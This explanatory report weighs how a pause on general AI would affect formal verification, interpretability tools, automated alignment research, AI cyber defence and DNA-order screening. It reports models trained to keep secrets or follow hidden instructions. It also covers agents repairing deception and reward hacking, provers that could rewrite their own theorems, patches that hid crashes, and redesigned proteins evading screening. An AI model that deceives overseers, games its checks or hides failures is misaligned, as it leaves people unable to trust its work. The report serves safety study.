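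EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 AEGIS statements, with half an hour for each. It proved 84.1% of those about edge cases, but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts, which state what a function requires and guarantees. Each program was a single function with no lasting state, so a whole operating system would be much harder to verify. The verified seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, has fewer than 10,000 lines of C, and its first proof took human experts roughly 20 person-years.

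### What a hold would have held back

Suppose a hold had frozen general models at the end of 2025 but allowed narrow training to continue. Seed-Prover 1.5 left about 80 of 660 PutnamBench problems unsolved, whereas EasyProver left three of 672 ten months later. Specialised systems would have kept improving in the meantime, so the loss in competition mathematics might have been small. It would probably have been larger in program verification, where Goedel-Code-Prover solved between half and two-thirds of the tasks in early 2026 and EasyProver solved nearly all of them on two of the same three tests. Some of that gain came from better search, which a hold on training would not have prevented.

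Specialised provers have depended a good deal on progress in general models, so an earlier hold would have set them back much more. If developers had stopped improving general models in 2022, DeepSeek and the Goedel team would not have had the base models they built their provers on, and DeepMind would not have had Gemini to translate millions of problems for AlphaProof.

A hold that started now would set formal verification back less, provided that people could keep running existing models, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows. Fable 5 can already complete most of the standard tests. Even without a stronger model, longer searches, better proof libraries and faster checkers might settle many of the AEGIS statements that Fable 5 failed to prove in half an hour. A hold would also remove ARIA's reason for cancelling its specialised machine learning, which was that general models would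 soon supply the missing abilities by default.

These estimates compare systems with different budgets, dates and software. A cleaner experiment would run EasyProver with several generations of general model, and with a version of each that had extra training on proofs. If the older models with extra training matched the newer ones without it, holding general capability would do little harm to theorem proving.

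General ability may matter more in deciding what to prove. Liu and colleagues used their system to formalise recent work on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of results in mathematical analysis. Two human experts and the system wrote more than 8,000 lines of Lean in under two weeks, and the system introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own. When it found a false statement, it corrected it and carried on, whereas an ordinary specialised prover can only try to prove the statement or its negation.

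The ability to rewrite a theorem is useful to a mathematician but dangerous in a security check, because the system can make its own task easier. EasyProver freezes the theorem for that reason. If a general model helps to write specifications, a person has to review each one before the proof begins.

### What a proof leaves out

As provers improve, people have to rely more on the specifications and assumptions, which Ammann identifies as the part humans most need to understand and audit. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon be able to write specifications for the greatest dangers from AI. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as reliable as the model used to describe it.

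Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of that risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

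Biology is harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence could never cause harm would require an accurate simulation of its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Better provers would not help much without an accurate model of the body.

A large language model poses the same difficulty. To prove that a chatbot is harmless, somebody would first have to define harm as a mathematical condition on its outputs. Dickson points out that a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context, so the condition would also have to cover the readers and their circumstances, and nobody knows how to write such a condition. Researchers can state much narrower ones, such as that a tiny change to a picture must never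 change the label an image classifier gives it, but a classifier that meets this condition could still be used to do harm. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and they recommend starting with easier ones.

This is a problem for any hold that would end only when developers could offer provable guarantees, one of the options Finke discusses. If those guarantees had to cover harmlessness in general, better provers might not end the hold any sooner.

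Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, supports using AI to build verified software but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it cannot replace work on AI safety. He also thinks building verified tools instead of general AI would be uncompetitive. A hold that bound every developer would weaken the second objection, since no rival could gain by continuing with general AI, but the first would remain.

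### What people can specify now

A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks a stronger claim than some advocates make. They do not need to prove that no DNA sequence is harmful to build a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The commenter also mentions a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. People can specify all of these without defining harm.

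Tegmark and Omohundro give similar examples, including encrypted communication and the systems that control critical infrastructure. They note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros. An AI company could use verified login and storage systems to protect a model's weights from theft, and a verified sandbox (a closed environment for running a model) to ensure that messages leave only through a monitored channel. The specification would describe the sandbox, so it would apply whatever the model inside was trying to do.

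An American military research programme called HACMS provides practical evidence for this approach. In it, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the open internet instead of dedicated wires.

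The guarantees would still have limits that users could easily forget. A proof that nobody can log in without valid credentials does not stop a thief with a stolen password. Dickson adds that somebody must check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden components or manufacturing defects, which could require continual physical inspection. He thinks AI companies are unlikely to volunteer for that, but a hold like MIRI's would already require inspectors at every large computing site. Verified chips could also help enforce such a hold by blocking training that the inspectors had not approved.

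## Automated interpretability: how narrow the tools can be

Lean can reject a wrong proof, but nobody has an equally reliable check on a claim about what part of a neural network does. Researchers instead test how well the claim predicts the network's behaviour. AI systems can now write such claims and run many of the tests. How much a hold would slow this work depends on whether it needs strong general models or whether modest models with narrow training are good enough.

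### The describe-and-score loop

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. A neuron is a single unit in one of those layers, and its activation is the number it produces for a given token. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much older OpenAI model. The method, as later researchers refined it, has five steps.

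1. Run a large collection of text through the model under study (the subject) and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. Pick out the excerpts where the activation is highest.
3. Show them to a second model, the explainer, which writes a short description, such as "terms related to reinforcement learning".
4. Give the description to a third model, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some fresh excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10.
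5. Score the match between the predicted and real activations, and keep the best of several descriptions.

The usual score is a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless description:

score = covariance(predicted, real) ÷ (standard deviation of predicted × standard deviation of real)

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a neuron that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". In "Please don't stop here because the bus stop is closed", its activation might be 10 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other nine words. The correct description would score 1. The description "the word stop" would predict 10 for both and score 0.67. But most test excerpts are ones in which the neuron was very active, so nearly every "stop" in them will follow "don't" or "won't". The broad description will score almost as well as the correct one, although it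 is wrong about most uses of the word.

### Small models trained to write descriptions

OpenAI found that when researchers simply prompt a general model to describe neurons, more capable models write descriptions that score higher on average. Even GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. On that evidence, a hold on general capability would also limit how well this method could describe neurons.

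In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research laboratory Transluce found that narrow training could make up for some of the ability a small model lacks. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and then trained it on the highest-scoring ones. Before this training, the model needed 150 attempts at a neuron to match what it achieved in 50 afterwards. They then used the trained model's best descriptions to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, which scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini.

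The trained GPT-4o-mini described all 458,752 neurons of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B for about $21,000, or less than five cents each. On 100 random neurons, its descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The machine wrote 25 descriptions per neuron, while the expert wrote about three. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have favoured the machine. A larger simulator without that training still gave the machine a slightly higher score, 0.38 against the expert's 0.34.

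The low cost matters because there is so much to describe. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into a larger number of cleaner "features". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could have hundreds of millions or even billions of features. At Transluce's price, a billion descriptions would cost $46 million. Transluce has since released another trained simulator for scoring feature descriptions.

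These explainers have a narrow objective and output, but they start from models trained on broad data. A model can label a neuron "terms related to reinforcement learning" only if its training covered English and some material on reinforcement learning. An exemption for this work would therefore have to allow narrow training on top of a general model, although that model can be far less capable than frontier models.

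### Models that read another model's activations

A newer design replaces the separate descriptions with a model that answers questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built such models by training a copy of the subject. They run the subject on some text and save its activations. They then give the copy a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by a row of question marks as placeholders. In an early layer, they add one saved activation to the copy's own activation at each placeholder:

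new activation = own activation + (length of own activation) × (saved activation ÷ its length)

If the copy's activation has length 50 and the saved one has length 200, they scale the saved one down to 50 before adding it, so that a strong signal doesn't overwhelm the copy.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about the subject's hidden instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words before or after the activations it received. Training took 10 hours on a single H100 for a subject with eight billion weights, and 90 hours on a similar chip for one with 70 billion. At the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, the longer run used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the limit their draft sets for further training of an existing model.

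Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In another test, the models followed coded instructions that they would not reveal, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that never looked inside the model beat the oracle by having the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is".

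High scores on such tests can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. Its answers would then seem to reveal the model's hidden state but contain only what a reader could get from the text.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make the answers easier to check. An encoder reduces each token's activations to at most 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768, and the decoder, again a copy of the subject with some added training, sees only those concepts. A person can therefore trace an answer back to the concepts behind it. When the subject refused harmful requests, its explanation was usually that it was protecting the user, but the decoder's explanation was legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active. Huang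 and colleagues present this use of the decoder as speculative. Restricting the decoder to these concepts has little effect on performance on simple questions about the user, but lowers it on some complex tasks.

In both designs, the explainer starts with the same general ability as the model it explains, so the experiments cannot easily isolate what general ability contributes. They do show that narrow training matters. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and test that Karvonen and colleagues tried, the oracle did best with all three kinds of training data. The concepts that Huang and colleagues extracted also became easier to interpret with more training, but the gains began to level off after about 100 million tokens. *Building Better Activation Oracles* predicts that the largest improvements will come from a better training task, which researchers could look for during a hold.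 But they would need the weights of the model being explained, so for closed models the company would have to do the work or give outsiders access.

### Agents that run the experiments

With the tools above, a person still has to decide what to ask, but an agent can choose its own experiments. Bau Lab, a university research group, describes an early example called MAIA on its page *Automated Interpretability*. MAIA is built on GPT-4V, a general OpenAI model that can process images. Given a question about a neuron in an image model, MAIA proposes inputs, examines the activations, and uses them to choose the next inputs. For example, if a neuron seems to respond to neckties, MAIA can edit the tie out of a photograph and check whether the activation falls.

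Auditing agents look for bad behaviour in a whole model. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, has one model invent a scenario and talk to the target over several turns, while a judge model scores the worst thing the target does. This needs no access to the target's internals. The auditor has to play a customer, a colleague or a criminal convincingly, so a model trained only on interpretability probably could not do the job.

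Agents can also use narrow tools. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle to an agent that had to find out what had changed in models after extra training on bad advice, for example about risky investments. The agent did about as well as it had with an earlier tool that needed about 100 trial runs of tuning, while the oracle could be used immediately.

This design depends most directly on general capability. Huang and colleagues describe such agents as limited by off-the-shelf models that haven't been trained for interpretability. A hold would prevent improving the agents with more capable general models, but would still allow specialised training and better tools.

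### The August 2026 study of automated researchers

After an audit finds a failure, someone still has to repair it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automates one kind of repair with an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour, generates similar cases, and adjusts the mixture of training data until the failure rate falls. On an outside test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, the agent reduced the failure rate of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 68% to 42%, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

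In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the agents much more freedom. The study first appeared on Anthropic's research blog under the stronger title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covered sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and the concealment of uncertainty.

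For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, wrote the code and shared their results. Each method could train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the distance to a perfect result it covered:

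share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model whose honesty score rises from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on those tests. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 5% on a third has a geometric mean of only 32%, against an ordinary average of 55%, so neglecting one test lowers the score sharply.

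Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several tests was important. One team that optimised against a single prompt-injection test closed 71% of the gap on that test but lost 12% on one unseen test and gained only 2% on another.

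The human comparison covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. They warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts, which biases it upwards. They also note that researchers at leading companies might have done better. On three of the failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general ability and scored above zero, but this is much less surprising given that the humans never saw any results.

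Anthropic's own summary shows how much the choice of comparison matters. On deception, it reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average across six researchers. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human method.

The repairs may also have done more damage than the headline suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their tests were so small that they could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

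### How much depended on a frontier model

Chen and colleagues removed the agents' shared forum, literature review and internet access one at a time, but did not replace Opus 4.8 with a weaker model on the same tasks. The effect of general capability is therefore uncertain, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Some of the evidence suggests that the agents succeeded mainly by trying many known ideas quickly. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. The best methods also gained little over average ones in Petri's audits. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method cut the harm score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner cut it to 2.1. On deception, the mid-ranked method did as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two failures. But if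 the pattern holds more widely, a somewhat weaker researcher might achieve most of the benefit.

Comparison with an earlier study suggests that newer models need less human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, for about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had closed 23% after a week of tuning older methods. The Opus 4.6 agents did much better when each started from a different direction. In the later study, Opus 4.8 gained nothing from human starting ideas, even when its five agents had different ones. The two studies used different tasks, so greater capability is only one possible explanation.

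The reverse arrangement also worked fairly well. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 is a strong general model, so this result is only weak evidence about narrow ones.

Anthropic could run a cheap, direct test by repeating the study with several generations of Claude and measuring how quickly the results get worse. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost under $1,000 per failure, plus the cost of chips for training.

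Researchers would keep access to Opus 4.8 under a hold that let people continue running existing models. But they might lose out on a later model that could handle failures nobody yet knows how to measure, and this study depended on measurement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people struggle to supervise. Automated researchers could then produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with errors that neither they nor the humans notice. More capable agents might notice more of these errors but also write more convincing cases.

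### Microscope AI

Interpretability could also let people benefit from a powerful model without deploying it. Evan Hubinger described this idea, microscope AI, in the same 2020 essay as his STEM AI, drawing on the views of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a model only to predict data, and use interpretability tools to check that it was not pursuing aims of its own. They would then study its internals to find out what it had learned, and people would act on that knowledge themselves. For example, a model trained on medical records might have learned that a certain combination of blood results precedes kidney failure. Doctors could use that pattern without consulting the model about a patient.

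Somebody has to train a general model powerful enough to know things that people don't before researchers can study it. A hold would forbid that training, even if strict use restrictions kept the model undeployed. Researchers could still study existing general models, or new models trained only on scientific data.

The clearest demonstrations involve narrow networks. In Tegmark's tiny addition example, a tool turned a network's method into a short program. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions that used those ideas. Work on language models has mostly recovered facts that researchers had planted and so already knew. Choi and colleagues also note that their descriptions cover what a neuron responds to but not how the model reaches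 a decision. A microscope would often need to explain the decision, because a list of what a model notices about kidney patients doesn't give a doctor a rule to apply.

### Tools built for today's models

If interpretability tools work only on the models that researchers tuned them on, much of the work done during a hold could be wasted when development resumes.

There is some evidence that tools that work on one model may work less well on another. Bau Lab reports that scores in the describe-and-score loop fall sharply as the subject model gets larger. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained only half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data. Settings can fail to transfer even between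 models of similar size. When Zhang and colleagues reused settings from a Qwen model on a Llama model, the Llama model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%.

The best reply is that only the training method has to carry over, since researchers can rebuild the tool for each new model. Karvonen and colleagues used much the same method for four models, including the closed model Claude Haiku 3.5, and a new oracle costs little to train. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it studies, so it scales with that model. The repair methods that Chen and colleagues tested on larger models kept working after retraining.

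The objection has little force during the hold, because the models people need to understand stop changing. It applies again to the first model trained afterwards, and the size of the step to that model matters a great deal. None of these studies tested a recipe across a thousandfold jump in effective compute, which a long hold on training alone could produce. Raising a cap in small steps would let researchers rebuild their tools at each step and check whether they still worked.

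## Cyber defence and biosecurity: how narrow the tools can be

Cyber defence and biosecurity both protect people from attackers who may be using the same tools as the defenders, but they work with different material. Software security involves reading and writing code and English documents about it, so its best AI tools run on general models. Much of biology involves protein and DNA sequences, which a model can learn to predict very well without training on any ordinary text.

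### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams had built systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. Each system ran for about 143 hours on open-source programs in C and Java, with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The organisers had hidden 63 flaws in the programs. They invented most of these, modelling them on old ones, so that they could not have appeared in the language models' training data. A system scored points for an input that made a program fail, which proves that a flaw is real, and more points for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program.

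Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the code and records of all seven systems. Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, a standard method of testing software. A fuzzer runs a program on many slightly altered inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the code, and records any that cause a crash. Because it has no understanding of the program, it works poorly when inputs must follow a complex format. The language models read the code, wrote better starting inputs for the fuzzer, and picked out suspicious functions to test directly. Five of the systems also reused the models' failed attempts as starting inputs for the fuzzer.

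To patch a bug, a language model suggested the cause of the crash and wrote a fix. Ordinary software then rebuilt the program, checked that the crash no longer happened and, in most systems, ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model tried again.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 hidden flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA also gives an average cost of $152 per task, but a task could be any scored result, including a correct judgement on another tool's warning. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, by second-placed Trail of Bits, puts the teams' total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $8,300 per patched flaw, which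 overstates what one team would pay because several teams often repaired the same flaw.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. The teams then competed for a bonus prize by searching other important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

To see how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer alone on the same programs. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. In 15 of those cases, the task specified which lines of code had recently changed, so the system had much less to search.

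Patching was less reliable than the totals suggest. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent. Its patches passed every automatic check in 53 cases, but human experts rejected 20 of these. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without repairing the defect, and others changed what the program did in ways its tests did not cover. Even the more accurate finalists got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong.

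These systems were narrow in purpose and output, but the models inside them were general. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Theori, which came third, mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI reasoning models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, and its leader said the system would still function without its non-AI parts. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models and split the work into small steps that mid-priced models could handle. Its second place is weak evidence that this was the better approach, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to how reliably the systems ran.

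### Security skill as a by-product of general training

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

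Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to do this. It says the skill came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. If this is right, a developer cannot keep improving a model's programming without also improving its security skill. A hold on general capability would then also limit what AI can do for attackers, even if its rules did not mention cyber security.

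The account is plausible, though it comes from the company itself and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Finding a security flaw is similar to ordinary debugging, which developers reward heavily in training, and in the small-model experiments transfer was strongest between subjects that need long chains of checkable steps.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the model independently. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether it could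 attack a well-defended system.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in six of ten attempts, compared with three for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Chance could explain part of the difference, but the later version was also the first model to complete a second range, which the earlier version had failed. Scores were still rising at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so anyone who can pay for longer runs can get more out of the same model.

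AISI also estimates the length of the security tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. The similar rates fit Anthropic's account, but they would also fit if developers had been deliberately training models for both security and general software tasks.

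### Small models shown the right code

The security company AISLE disputes the idea that defenders need a frontier model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models a function from the FreeBSD operating system in which Mythos Preview had found a flaw. All eight detected it, including one that uses 3.6 billion weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, only one of the eight worked out the whole problem, and one labelled the code sound.

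Fort acknowledges that these were not complete searches, since someone had already picked out the right function from an enormous body of code and explained its purpose. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main criticism and adds that the models received hints. Fort replied to critics that these "toy experiments" are separate from the record of his company, AISLE, in real software, which includes more than 180 flaws that outsiders have confirmed. But AISLE found those flaws with a mixture of models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't show that small models would be enough.

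After a reader's challenge, Fort also gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. They correctly called it safe in only six of the 18 attempts. A tool that often raises false alarms is nearly useless on a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a tool catches all ten. If it also flags 1% of the sound functions, its users have about 100 false alarms to sort through; if it flags two-thirds, they have more than 6,600. The real rate should be lower, since a newly repaired function looks a lot like a flawed one, but small models seem weakest at avoiding false alarms.

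Narrow training may help small models with security tasks. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites IBM's CyberPal 2.0, a family of security models with 4 to 20 billion weights that matched or beat frontier models on security benchmarks. One of those benchmarks involves matching a reported flaw to the right category of weakness, which is useful to defenders but much easier than searching a large program for an unreported flaw.

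Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on developing exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws, separately from the evidence on finding flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at developing exploits (range 3 to 13 months), but its improvement at finding flaws was unclear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also given its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose developers had already run other AI tools over its code.

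Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantages for defenders are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. It has these advantages partly because it can often build an exploit, which confirms that a flaw is real. If a developer removed that ability so that the model was purely defensive, it would therefore probably be worse at defence.

### Releasing a model to defenders first

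Criminals can use a report that a program mishandles a certain message to attack the program before its developers repair it. The repair also reveals information about the flaw, because anybody can compare the old code with the new. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours, a task that used to take weeks.

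Suppose that half of the machines still running the old version install the update each week. An attacker who needs four weeks to build an exploit will find about 6% of the machines unprotected, while one who needs a few hours will find nearly all of them unprotected. Even if the defenders' tool for finding flaws is as good as the attacker's, it helps little unless people also install updates faster.

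Anthropic responded by giving the model to defenders first. Project Glasswing began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By June more than 200 companies and governments had access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced this with three levels of access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. OpenAI vets researchers and organisations in a similar way.

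These are use restrictions, so they depend on the company knowing its customers and keeping the weights secure. They also hinder honest users. When Anthropic released a related model to the public in June, its product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that the filters would block some legitimate security work. Large organisations can lobby for access, but small ones are also targets. At least one in five incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026).

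Small organisations can still get some help. CyberScoop reports that a security product running on Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone can use, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* reports that the company has also set aside $35 million of credit for people who help secure open-source software.

Restricted release gives defenders a head start, which ends when attackers get an equally good model. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that cheap models with powerful cyber skills are "around the corner". A hold that bound every developer would lengthen the head start, because nobody could train the next cheap model. It would not affect strong models whose weights people have already downloaded.

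### Models trained only on biology

AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 known structures and large databases of protein sequences. Its successors have extended the method to DNA and drug molecules. Evo 2, which Brixi and colleagues at the Arc Institute described in 2025, learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence by training on genomes from all domains of life. It can estimate whether an unfamiliar mutation is likely to damage a gene without having been trained for that task.

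Models trained only on DNA are the clearest cases of high ability without general ability. In the experiments on general models, narrow training mostly seemed to bring out skills the models had already learned in broad pretraining. A DNA model has no such skills. It cannot read an instruction, write a program or plan a task, so turning it into a general model would mean teaching it nearly everything.

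A limit on training compute would get this case wrong. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each of which is one token. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is more than twice the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty and about two-thirds of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. The Director-General could authorise such a run as medical technology, but a rule without exemptions would ban it along with general models of the same size.

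Narrow systems can still be dangerous. A model that predicts which changes to a protein will preserve its function can help a chemist improve a medicine, but the same prediction might help someone modify a harmful protein. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data for this reason. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) found that further training on viral sequences restored a modest amount of the missing ability. Arc Institute had published the weights, so nobody could limit access to vetted users as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

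General language models pose a different danger because they can explain laboratory methods and help a person who is stuck, even though they predict protein shapes less well than AlphaFold. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took it. Developers now check for this routinely, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers tests of whether the model could help someone to cause biological harm. A hold would stop this help from improving, but if it exempted narrow systems, biological design tools would keep getting better. That is why the 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a much lower compute threshold for biological models than for general ones.

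### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies screen orders with software that compares each sequence with a list of dangerous ones. If the match is close, a person reviews the order and the customer. A design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, so screening can stop a dangerous project no matter which AI system helped plan it.

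Screening software checks for resemblance to known proteins of concern, but AI tools can now redesign a protein so that it keeps its shape and resembles the original much less. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study published in *Science*, tested four screening tools on more than 70,000 variants of 72 such proteins, generated with openly available design software. Some of the tools missed many of the variants. The researchers worked with the tools' developers on patches before publishing anything, and the patched tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that were most likely to still work.

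The study was entirely computational, and the team used each variant's predicted structure to estimate whether it would work. Some of the variants that escaped might therefore be useless, as might some that the tools caught. Because 3% still escaped, companies have reason to check who is ordering as well as what they order. The researchers also left their most sensitive data with a biosecurity organisation that vets anyone who asks for it, much as security researchers withhold the details of a software flaw until developers have fixed it.

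Narrow design tools exposed the gap in screening, and developers closed it by updating specialised software. They did not need a stronger general model, so a hold on general capability would probably not have delayed the repair. But the repair protects people only when companies use the updated software and screen every order.

### Watching for new outbreaks

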